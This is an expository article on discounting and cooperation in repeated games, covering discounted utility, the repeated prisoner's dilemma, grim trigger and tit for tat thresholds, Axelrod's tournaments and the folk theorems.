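# Discounting and cooperation in repeated games

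## The discounted utility model and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 1937 to 1960

A repeated game models parties who face the same choice again and again. For example, two traders may exchange goods for money by post every month. Each sends a parcel before seeing the other's, so the seller can send spoiled goods and the buyer can send an empty envelope. A trader gains by cheating in any single month, but may lose the other's business and the gains from all later months. Whether that prospect keeps the traders honest depends on how much they value next month's gains today. Economists usually express this as the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. A trader with δ = 0.9 values a payoff of 10 next month the same as 9 today.

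The discount factor comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 model of how a single person spreads spending over time. Designers of learning algorithms use the same factor today and write it γ. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

### The stage game

The stage game is the game that the players repeat in every round. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, define it by a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each trader can cooperate (send what they promised) or defect (cheat), so each has four possible payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff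 S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A trader does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that researchers often add the condition 2R > T + S, so that taking turns defecting cannot beat steady cooperation. The condition holds here, since 6 is more than 5.

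Only two features of the four payoffs matter for most purposes. Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P makes mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection worth 0. The two remaining quantities are the gain from defecting on a cooperator, g = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector, ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P). In the example, g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5.

| Payoff to the row player (normalised payoff in brackets) | Other cooperates | Other defects |
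|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (1) | S = 0 (−ℓ = −0.5) |
| Defect | T = 5 (1 + g = 2) | P = 1 (0) |

In theory, this rescaling does not change how anyone should play. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 experimental papers and found that neither the scale nor the starting point of the payoffs had a statistically significant effect on cooperation. One of those experiments, which Kagel and Schley published in 2013, had the same g and ℓ as the example here.

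A strategy in the repeated game specifies an action after every possible history of play. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching strategies while the other does not. A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that would be foolish to carry out, because the player making it may never have to do so. Game theorists therefore usually require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy after any history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce, so every threat is credible. "Always defect" by both players is a subgame perfect equilibrium at any δ, and the remaining question is when cooperation can be one too.

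### Samuelson's formula

Economists before Samuelson used many motives to explain people's attitudes to the future. John Rae, who began the subject in 1834, wrote about the wish to leave something to one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasure. Irving Fisher added foresight and fashion in 1930. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, describe how Samuelson's five-page article condensed these motives into a single parameter.

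He was after something else at the time. As Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows, Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction each level of income brings. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spends it over a fixed period while the unspent part earns interest, and he proposed to infer the person's utility from the pace of the spending. For that he needed a formula for the total that the person tries to make as large as possible:

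J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x) e^(−πt) dt

Here x is the rate of spending at time t, U(x) is the satisfaction it brings at that moment, b is the end of the period, and π is a constant rate at which the person discounts future satisfaction. Games proceed in rounds, so game theorists use the version with separate periods:

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

The discounted utility model multiplies the utility of each round by δ^t, where t is the delay in rounds. If ρ is the discount rate per round, then δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a rate of 25 percent gives δ = 0.8.

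Adding utilities from different dates makes sense only if the differences between them are meaningful, not just their order. Adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the ranking of infinite streams unchanged, but any other transformation can change it. Those two operations allow us to reduce the four payoffs to g and ℓ.

Samuelson did not think the formula described how people behave. He wrote that it was "completely arbitrary" to assume that an individual maximises an integral of this form, and that the limitations of his analysis "almost certainly vitiate it even from a theoretical point of view". He also denied any connection between this kind of utility and welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost immediately. Nobody had tested it, so Frederick and colleagues attribute its adoption largely to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest.

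### Koopmans's axioms

Tjalling Koopmans began with a ranking of infinite consumption streams and asked which conditions on the ranking would imply impatience. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, used five: continuity, sensitivity, stationarity, no complementarity between periods, and the existence of a best and a worst stream. He proved that these conditions imply impatience, at least for certain broad classes of streams.

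Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, state the conditions for constant discounting more cleanly. Here αx denotes the stream that begins with outcome α and continues with stream x one period late.

- Sensitivity: for some α, β and x, the stream αx is strictly better than βx. What happens in the first period matters at least sometimes.
- Initial-tradeoff independence: αβx is at least as good as α′β′x exactly when αβy is at least as good as α′β′y. Tradeoffs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes afterwards.
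- Stationarity: αx is at least as good as αy exactly when x is at least as good as y. If two streams start alike, one can drop the common start, move everything else forward by a period, and keep the ranking.

Suppose one of the traders prefers 3, 3, 3, … to 5, 1, 1, …, the payoffs from cheating now if the partner then defects forever. Stationarity implies that this trader also prefers 3, 3, 3, 3, … to 3, 5, 1, 1, …. So if cheating is not worth it this month, planning to cheat next month is not worth it either.

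Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that these conditions, together with a complete and consistent ranking, continuity and two technical requirements about the distant future, hold exactly when the ranking follows the discounted sum with some δ strictly between 0 and 1. The preferences then determine δ uniquely. They also repair two gaps in Koopmans's treatment. He never stated which streams the ranking covered, and he did not foresee that his axioms require utility to be bounded. Neither gap matters much in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where every round's payoff lies between S and T.

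Because the value of a stream is a weighted sum, δ has to be below 1. If δ were 1 or more, a better payoff in every round would add at least as much each time as it did in the first, so the total would grow without limit and no stream could be best. The HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* describes the ethical problem with not discounting for a planner who weighs generations. The infinitely many remaining generations would outweigh any finite number, so the planner could ruin one generation for a minute gain to all the rest. According to Frederick and colleagues, Koopmans wanted only to show that impatience follows logically from certain, arguably unrealistic, conditions. He was not recommending the model, but most readers missed the qualification and took his axioms as a further reason to use the formula.

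### The value of a stream

If a player receives x in every round forever, the payoffs after the first round are the same stream delayed by one round. The value V of the stream therefore satisfies V = x + δV, which gives V = x/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.75, permanent cooperation in the running example is worth 3/0.25 = 12 and permanent defection is worth 1/0.25 = 4.

Such totals grow with δ and are awkward to compare with the payoffs of a single round. Game theorists usually multiply them by (1 − δ). The weights on successive rounds become (1 − δ), (1 − δ)δ, (1 − δ)δ² and so on, which sum to 1, and the value of a stream becomes a weighted average of its payoffs. Permanent cooperation is then worth 3 again and permanent defection 1. The stream 5, 1, 1, … is worth 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 in total, or 2 after normalisation. That is less than 3, so at δ = 0.75 a trader who expects cheating to end all cooperation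 does better to stay honest. (The lowest δ at which mutual cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium is the equilibrium threshold.)

Normalised values also show that, when 2R > T + S, the traders earn more together by cooperating steadily than by taking turns at cheating. If they take turns, the one who cheats first receives 5, 0, 5, 0, …, with a normalised value of 5/(1 + δ), or about 2.86 at δ = 0.75, and the other gets about 2.14. Their values sum to 5 at every δ, against 6 from steady cooperation. Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, state the general point that, with standard preferences and a common discount factor, players can reach the same payoffs in the repeated game as in the stage game, so they cannot create value by swapping gains now for gains later.

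### Impatience and the chance that play ends

In Samuelson's model, a person discounts the future out of impatience. A player in a repeated game may also discount it because the next round may never come. In *Infinitely Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call these two interpretations of the discount factor δ equivalent. Either the agent cares more about the near term, or the agent cares equally about all rounds but the game ends after any given round with probability 1 − δ.

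Both can operate at once. Let p be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. Let r be the rate of impatience per unit of time (Samuelson's π) and Δ the length of a round. A payoff k rounds ahead arrives after a time kΔ, so impatience gives it a weight of e^(−rkΔ). It arrives at all only if play continues k times in a row, which has probability pᵏ. The product of the two is δᵏ, with

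δ = p·e^(−rΔ)

If traders have a rate of impatience of 5 percent a year and a 90 percent chance of another exchange after each one, δ is about 0.86 when they trade once a year, about 0.896 when they trade monthly, and just under 0.9 when they trade daily. However fast they trade, δ cannot rise above p, the chance of another exchange. Faster trading brings δ close to 1 only if the chance of a break per round also shrinks, as it does when breaks come at a steady rate λ per year. In that case p = e^(−λΔ), and δ = e^(−(r+λ)Δ).

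In the formula, a lower p and a higher r have the same effect. This is correct for a player who maximises the expected sum of payoffs, but not for one who dislikes risk to the total. Suppose that p = 0.5, that there is no impatience, and that the partner answers any cheating by defecting for ever. If the match lasts N rounds, an honest trader collects 3N, and one who cheats from the start collects 5 + (N − 1), or N + 4. Since N averages 2, both totals average 6. A player who maximises the expected total is therefore indifferent, as is an impatient player with δ = 0.5 in a game that never ends. But the honest trader's total varies three times as widely as the cheat's. Half of all matches stop after one round, leaving the honest trader with 3 and the cheat with 5. A player who dislikes this risk will strictly prefer to cheat. In the endless game the payoffs are certain, so this risk does not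 arise.

Experimenters create a discount factor by ending a game at random with a known probability, and must then decide which rounds to pay for. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, show that paying for all rounds reproduces discounted utility if subjects maximise expected utility and are risk-neutral, while paying for the last round alone works whatever their attitude to risk. Last-round payment works because, if the game continues after each round with probability p and the first round is round 0, round k is the last with probability (1 − p)pᵏ, which is the weight that normalised discounted utility with δ = p puts on that round. Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, prove that no other payment scheme works for every attitude to risk. Even so, they cite a count by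 Azrieli and colleagues in which 56 percent of papers paid subjects for all rounds.

### What the model takes for granted

Frederick and colleagues list the psychological assumptions behind discounted utility, some of which are harmless in a repeated game. Repeating one stage game with fixed payoffs, for instance, already implies that tastes stay the same from period to period. Positive time preference, which they find questionable, is not needed, because the chance that play ends keeps δ below 1 even for a perfectly patient player. Five assumptions do matter, and two of these concern things the list did not need to cover, because it was made for a single person choosing among certain outcomes.

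The discount rate must be constant. If a player prefers one dated outcome to another, delaying both by the same time must not change the preference. Preferences are then time-consistent, meaning that the player still wants to follow a plan made today when its date arrives. Samuelson recognized this in 1937. Frederick and colleagues add that the player must also apply the same rate at every date. Someone who discounts all future rounds at one constant rate today and at another constant rate tomorrow will still abandon plans. Present bias, an extra discount on everything that is not immediate, violates the assumption in a different way.

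Utility must be separable over time, so that a payoff of 3 is worth the same whether the previous round's payoff was 5 or 0. Players may still punish past cheating, because their strategies can depend on earlier rounds even though the utility of a payoff cannot. Neither founder of the model thought separability was realistic for consumption. Samuelson remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday would affect his choice between wine and milk today, and Koopmans conceded that there was no clear reason why goods should complement each other only within one period. Separability also keeps δ fixed during play. Koopmans had shown, as Kochov and Song point out, that without separability the rate of time preference may vary with the level of consumption.

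Under the standard model, players do not care how risk is spread over time. Kochov and Song compare two ways of mixing permanent mutual cooperation with one player always cooperating while the other always defects. The players can toss a coin once and keep to the result for ever, or toss it again in every round. With the payoffs above, the player who may be exploited expects an average of 1.5 either way, and the model treats that player as indifferent. Many people would not be indifferent, because a single toss can leave them with 0 in every round, while repeated tosses let good rounds offset bad ones.

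All players must share one δ, and each must know it. Samuelson and Koopmans had no reason to consider this requirement because they modeled a single person. Jackson and colleagues start with a separate discount factor for each player and then assume a common one "for now". A trader who wants to know whether a threat will deter another trader needs to know the other's discount factor. Impatience is a fact about the other trader's mind, unlike the continuation probability, which an outsider may be able to observe or even set.

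Finally, the agent who gains from cheating must be the same one who later bears the loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether such a lasting agent exists even within a single human life. He argued that no enduring self exists to which all future utility belongs, and that as the psychological connections between our present and later selves weaken, the later selves become somewhat like other people, so it need not be irrational to care less about them. Frederick and colleagues consider this the most compelling argument for positive time preference, but it does not seem to explain how people actually discount. When Shane Frederick asked people how similar they were to themselves five years earlier and expected to be five years later, he found no relation between their answers and their discount rates for money. In a repeated game, the assumption can fail even if Parfit is wrong.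 If the clerk who sends the empty envelope has left the firm by the time the other trader retaliates, the firm bears a loss that the clerk did not take into account, however patient the clerk was.

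## How patient players must be to cooperate, 1950s to 1981

There is a lowest δ at which the traders can stay honest, provided they do not know which exchange will be their last. If they do know, even perfectly patient traders will cheat from the first month.

### A known last round

Suppose the traders agree to exchange parcels exactly ten times. In the tenth month they have no later business to lose, so they face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and both cheat. In the ninth month, both know they will cheat in the tenth whatever happens now, so honesty gains them nothing and they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth month, the seventh, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, shows that the only subgame perfect equilibrium is defection in every round, for any finite number of rounds and any δ, including δ = 1.

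Threats that are not credible cannot sustain cooperation either. Any plan in which someone cooperates has a last round in which this happens. A trader who cooperates in that round would gain immediately by defecting, and would lose nothing by defecting in every later round, because the plan already has both traders defecting in those rounds. So traders never actually cooperate in a Nash equilibrium, although their strategies may include cooperating after histories that never occur.

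The argument works only if the stage game has a single equilibrium. If there are two, players can use the better one as a reward. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 5, cheating on a cooperator gives 6, and the two equilibria give each player 4 and 1. Over two rounds, the players can cooperate first, then play the equilibrium worth 4 if both cooperated and the one worth 1 if not. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 3 a round later, so cooperation in the first round holds if δ is at least 1/3. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit Benoit and Krishna, among others, with the general result. This result does not help the traders, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

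Backward induction also needs the number of rounds to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible.

### Slight doubt about the opponent

In experiments with a fixed number of rounds, people often cooperate for at least part of the game and earn more than the theory predicts. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that rational, self-interested players might do this too. In its main model, one player thinks there is a small probability ε that the other can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Each player adds up the payoffs from all rounds without discounting.

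In this argument, the buyer is unsure about the seller, and the normalised payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The argument has three main steps.

1. If the seller ever departs from tit for tat, it becomes common knowledge that the seller is an ordinary player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game, which is worth 0.
2. The buyer can cooperate until the seller defects, and defect from then on. With n rounds left, this earns n if the seller really is committed to tit for tat, and loses at most ℓ if not. The buyer can therefore expect at least εn − ℓ, which is large when n is large.
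3. An ordinary seller who imitates tit for tat gets almost as much as the buyer does, because the two totals can differ by no more than 1 + g + ℓ. A seller who stops imitating gets at most 1 + g once, and then nothing.

An ordinary seller therefore imitates tit for tat with certainty when enough rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues proved that any number above (2(1 + g) + 4ℓ + 2ε)/ε is enough. With g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, this is 2 + 6/ε, or 62 rounds if ε is 10 percent and 602 if it is 1 percent. They also showed that if the players avoid any equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another, both cooperate at least until the number of rounds left falls to one more than this bound. The bound does not depend on the length of the game, so with ε at 1 percent, such players in a game of 10,000 rounds cooperate for at least the first 9,397.

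The same bound guarantees nothing for a game of 100 rounds, but the bounds are loose. In one case where the opponent is almost certain to be committed to tit for tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one.

The players can still cooperate when the buyer knows that the seller is an ordinary player but the seller is not sure that the buyer knows. The seller then imitates tit for tat, hoping to deceive the buyer, and the buyer pretends to be deceived because both gain from it. Kreps and colleagues showed that one can add further layers of such uncertainty indefinitely. Cooperation until near the end is rational as long as the seller's type is not common knowledge.

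The kind of doubt matters more than its size. If each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation too much to be tempted to cheat, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If only one player has this doubt, both defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin later showed that they could approximate any payoffs above the minmax level in a long finite game by choosing which kind of irrationality the players suspect, even if its probability is arbitrarily small. Slight doubt can therefore explain cooperation, but it can explain almost any other pattern equally well. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

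### The folk theorem without discounting

Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because the parties value later agreements that cheating would destroy. He added that parties with only one deal to make can split it into parts so that they have future dealings. Several game theorists in the 1950s suspected that rational players could cooperate if a game had no last round, because backward induction would have nowhere to start. Luce and Raiffa discussed the idea in their 1957 textbook. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the result is called the "folk theorem" because of this shared belief. Robert Aumann gave the first precise and general proof in 1959.

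The folk theorem states that the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least the minmax payoff. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can reach it on average by mixing outcomes of the stage game. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Each trader's minmax payoff is 1, because a trader who always defects gets at least 1, and the other can prevent anything more by defecting too. To support any payoffs that meet both conditions, the players follow a plan that produces them and, as Sorin (2023) explains, hold anyone who departs from it to the minmax payoff from then on.

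Steady cooperation, worth 3 to each trader, meets the condition. Permanent mutual defection also meets it, as does a plan in which both traders cooperate in one month out of three and only the seller cheats in the other two. Under that plan the seller averages about 4.33 and the buyer exactly 1. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible without giving any reason to expect it.

Aumann's theorem also gives no figure for δ, because its players do not discount. Their total payoffs would grow without limit, so he had them care about the long-run average instead. If a trader cheats once and the other then defects forever, the cheater's first n payoffs average 1 + 4/n, which falls to 1 as n grows. The average would still fall to 1 if the temptation payoff were 5,000 instead of 5. A one-time gain, however large, therefore cannot make up for a permanent loss. An impatient player does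 weigh the size of the temptation against future losses, so the theorem cannot be used to work out how patient players must be to cooperate.

Credible threats are also easy to find when players judge payoffs by their long-run average. Aumann's 1959 result concerned Nash equilibria, whose threats need not be credible. In the 1970s Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, obtained the same payoffs in subgame perfect equilibrium. In their construction, players punish a cheat only until the gain from cheating is gone, then return to the original plan. Anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target, and so does anyone who fails to punish that failure. A punishment of limited length does not reduce the punisher's long-run average, but it does reduce the punisher's payoff once players discount. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that there may then be significantly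 fewer subgame perfect outcomes than Nash outcomes.

### Friedman's theorem and the grim trigger condition

Friedman (1971) introduced discounting in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. "Supergame" is an older word for an infinitely repeated game. He proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game does. The players follow the agreed plan until someone departs from it, and then play that equilibrium forever.

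Friedman discussed only Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that his strategies are also subgame perfect, since no player can gain by deviating from a stage-game equilibrium that everyone else will play in every remaining round. His theorem covers fewer outcomes than Aumann's because it excludes payoffs between a player's minmax payoff and their payoff in that equilibrium, but its condition on δ is easy to work out.

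In the prisoner's dilemma, Friedman's strategy is grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose both traders use it and nobody has cheated so far. In normalised payoffs, a trader who stays honest gets 1 in every round:

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

A trader who cheats gets 1 + g now. The other trader then defects for ever, so the best the cheat can do is to defect too and get 0 in every later round. The total is 1 + g. Honesty is at least as good if

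1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ (1 + g)(1 − δ), or 1 ≥ 1 + g − δ(1 + g). Rearranging,

δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

In the original payoffs, this is (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, it equals 2/4, so the traders can stay honest if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.4, in the rescaled payoffs, honesty is worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and cheating is worth 2, so a trader does better by cheating. Cheating later does not help, because a trader who has not yet cheated faces the same choice in every round.

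The punishment is also credible. Once someone has cheated, each trader expects the other to defect in every remaining round whatever happens. A trader who then sent an honest parcel would lose ℓ and change nothing afterwards, so defecting is the best reply at every δ. The same is true for the trader who cheated, who also defects from then on under grim trigger.

No other strategy lets the traders cooperate in every round at a lower δ. A player who defects in every round gets at least 0 each time, whatever the opponent does. So a cheat can always secure a total of 1 + g, and no punishment in this game can reduce that. This makes g/(1 + g) the equilibrium threshold of the prisoner's dilemma. (In games where the minmax payoff is lower than every stage-game equilibrium, harsher punishments can bring the threshold down.)

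The formula omits ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector, because each trader is certain that the other will cooperate. This loss matters once a player is unsure of the other's strategy, and the risk-dominance threshold includes it.

The threshold applies only to cooperation by both players in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, the threshold is also 1/2. Below it, constant defection is the only equilibrium, but at exactly 1/2 there are many others. The traders can also take turns cheating, and defect forever if either breaks the pattern, because for them ℓ is smaller than g. The trader due to be cheated gets −ℓ now, 1 + g in the next round, and continues to alternate between the two. This is at least as good as the 0 from permanent defection if δ is at least ℓ/(1 + g), or 1/4. Traders with δ = 0.4 can therefore sustain this pattern, although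 they are too impatient to cooperate in every round.

### Firms that hold a monopoly price

The same calculation shows when competing firms can keep prices high, a form of cooperation that harms their customers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers n firms that sell the same product at the same constant unit cost. Each firm announces a price in every period. Customers buy only from the cheapest firm, or split equally among firms tied for the lowest price. If the firms met only once, competition would push the price down to cost and profits to zero.

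Let M be the profit that a monopolist would make in one period. If all n firms charge the monopoly price, each earns M/n per period, for a total of (M/n)/(1 − δ). A firm that undercuts the others very slightly takes the whole market and earns almost M. In the next period the others drop their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything again. The firms can hold the monopoly price if

(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M

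Dividing by M and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1/n ≥ 1 − δ, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

This is the grim trigger condition with g = n − 1. A firm that undercuts gains the other n − 1 firms' shares for one period, then loses its own share in every later period. The punishment is credible too, because a firm whose rivals sell at cost cannot make a profit at any price.

| Number of firms | Lowest δ | Highest discount rate per period |
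|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% |

At δ = 0.75, four firms can just sustain the monopoly price, but five cannot. With more firms, each has a smaller share of the market to protect and more of it to capture by undercutting the others.

The formula assumes that rivals see a price cut at once and respond in the next period. If they take k periods to respond, the firm that undercuts earns M in each of those periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With two firms, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 if the rival takes two periods to respond instead of one.

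### Axelrod's tournaments and tit for tat

Grim trigger is severe because it punishes a single defection forever. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for strategies that do well against many different opponents. He invited specialists to submit computer programs and had every program play every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the traders' game. In the first tournament each game lasted 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat was the simplest entry and got the highest score. Grim trigger scored lowest of the programs that never defected first.

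Axelrod then published an analysis and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62 from six countries. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again, although all the other entrants knew it had won before. This time each round had a 0.346 percent chance of being the last, so the continuation probability was 0.99654.

The tournaments gave the future so much weight that they could not show how patient players need to be. The results also depended on the other entries. A program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament, but it came twenty-fourth in the second, where several programs exploited its leniency. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to its limited set of strategies. This restriction created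 many equilibria with full cooperation and removed the one with full defection. When Nachbar ran new simulations that kept the equilibria of the finite game, cooperation could flourish for long periods but eventually died out.

Axelrod's 1981 stability condition does address patience. He imagined a population in which everyone uses tit for tat, and asked when a newcomer with a different strategy could do better than the rest. An opponent who plays tit for tat reacts only to the previous round, so a newcomer who gains by defecting at all has just two plans to consider. One is to defect in every round. This yields T once and P from then on, exactly as against grim trigger, and it does not pay if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The other is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which yields T, S, T, S and so on. Its total is (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), and it does not pay if

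(T + δS)/(1 − δ²) ≤ R/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ² gives T + δS ≤ R(1 + δ), or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Tit for tat is stable if it withstands both plans:

δ ≥ max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)]

For the traders, the two terms are 1/2 and 2/3, so δ must be at least 2/3. Under grim trigger, 1/2 was enough.

The difference arises because tit for tat allows a cheat to make amends. A trader who cheats and then sends one honest parcel suffers a single bad round before cooperation resumes. In normalised payoffs, the trader gains g now and loses 1 + ℓ in the next round, getting −ℓ instead of 1. At δ = 0.6, the gain is 1 and the discounted loss is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9, so cheating pays. Under grim trigger, the trader would lose 1 in every later round, a discounted total of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so cheating would not pay. Players must therefore be more patient to cooperate when the punishment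 is milder.

This holds only when ℓ is smaller than g. If ℓ is at least as large as g, a cheat loses so much by making amends that returning to cooperation is no better than defecting for ever, and the two strategies have the same threshold. If taking turns at cheating gives players at least as high an average payoff as steady cooperation (T + S ≥ 2R), the second term is 1 or more and tit for tat is not stable at any δ below 1.

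Tit for tat can also fall into alternating retaliation after a single defection, which grim trigger cannot. Joss, an entry in Axelrod's first tournament, played tit for tat except that it defected 10 percent of the time after the other side had cooperated. When it met tit for tat, its first unprovoked defection, in round six, set off alternating retaliations. Its second, in round 25, led to mutual defection for the rest of the game. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, whereas steady cooperation would have given each 600.

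In a subgame perfect equilibrium, both players must still want to follow their strategies after such a lapse. Suppose both traders use tit for tat, δ is 0.75, and the buyer has just cheated once. The seller must then retaliate now, the buyer must retaliate in the next round, and so on forever. This alternation gives the seller a normalised value of 5/(1 + δ), or about 2.86. If the seller instead ignores the offence and sends an honest parcel, cooperation resumes at once and is worth 3. The seller therefore prefers to forgive, so the threat meant to deter the buyer is not credible.

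Retaliating is worthwhile only if δ is at most (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 for the traders. But tit for tat deters cheating only if δ is at least 2/3. Both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3, and even then the strategy fails after a round in which both traders cheated. Tit for tat then requires them to defect for ever, for a normalised value of 1, whereas a trader who sends one honest parcel receives 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, for a normalised value of 2. Checking every possible history this way shows that tit for tat is subgame perfect only if g and ℓ are equal and δ is exactly g/(1 + g). The traders' g is twice their ℓ, so tit for tat is not subgame perfect for them at any δ.

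## What patience can and cannot guarantee, 1986 to 1991

Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein made punishments credible by threatening anyone who fails to punish, but their players did not discount. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which this chain of threats fails when players do. The punisher gets −2 in every round of the punishment, while the offender gets 0. The punisher will accept this only under threat of a longer punishment, which in turn must be enforced by the threat of an even longer one, and so on. The punishments can keep getting longer if players don't discount, but discounting makes distant rounds count for so little that a very long punishment is hardly worse than a long one. Each further level of threat therefore needs a higher discount factor δ, and these values approach 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough for every level.

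### The folk theorem with discounting

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin replaced the chain of threats with a single threat. If either player departs from the plan, both hold each other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan. If either departs during the punishment, the punishment restarts.

In the traders' game, this punishment is a spell of mutual cheating. If δ is 0.75 and the spell lasts one month, a trader who cheats receives 5, 1, 3, 3, …, with a normalised value of about 3.13, which is more than the 3 from honesty. If the spell lasts two months, the trader receives 5, 1, 1, 3, …, with a value of about 2.84, which is less than 3. Two months of punishment are therefore enough to deter cheating at this δ, whereas grim trigger would have the traders cheat each other forever.

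In other games, players may get less than their minmax payoff while they punish each other. The punishment must then be long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but short enough that a player would rather sit through it than receive the minmax payoff forever. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a suitable length exists whenever δ is close enough to 1. Their theorem for two players is this:

If a feasible pair of payoffs gives each player strictly more than their minmax payoff, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those average payoffs whenever the discount factor δ is below 1 but close enough to it.

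The proof lets players base their actions on a random signal that everyone sees, such as a coin toss, so they can mix outcomes in any proportion. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Dispensability of Public Randomization* (1991) showed that sufficiently patient players don't need the signal.

The number d depends on the payoffs, and the length of the punishment may depend on δ. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025), which studies strategies that stay in equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ, notes that players in the prisoner's dilemma who see each other's actions need only know that δ exceeds a certain threshold. They can then support any payoffs above the minmax level by rotating among outcomes and threatening permanent defection.

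### Three or more players

The theorem can fail with three players. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, each player chooses one of two options, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so everyone's minmax payoff is 0. Yet no equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

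To see why, suppose each player chooses at random, with any probabilities. There are only two options, so some two players must lean the same way, each choosing the same option with a probability of at least 1/2. The third can pick that option too and get at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Let α be the lowest payoff in any equilibrium. Some player could get at least 1/4 now by departing from that equilibrium, and at worst α afterwards, so

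α ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δα

This gives α ≥ 1/4 at every δ below 1. Without discounting, the players could support payoffs all the way down to 0.

The trouble is that the three players always get the same payoff, so nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender as well. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore added a condition called full dimensionality. The set of feasible payoffs above the minmax level must have as many dimensions as there are players, so for three players it must be a solid rather than a line or a flat surface. Under this condition, the theorem holds for any number of players. The strategies work as follows:

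1. Everyone follows the plan until some player j departs from it.
2. The others hold j to the minmax payoff for enough rounds to wipe out the gain.
3. Everyone then moves for good to a new plan, which pays each player other than j a small bonus.

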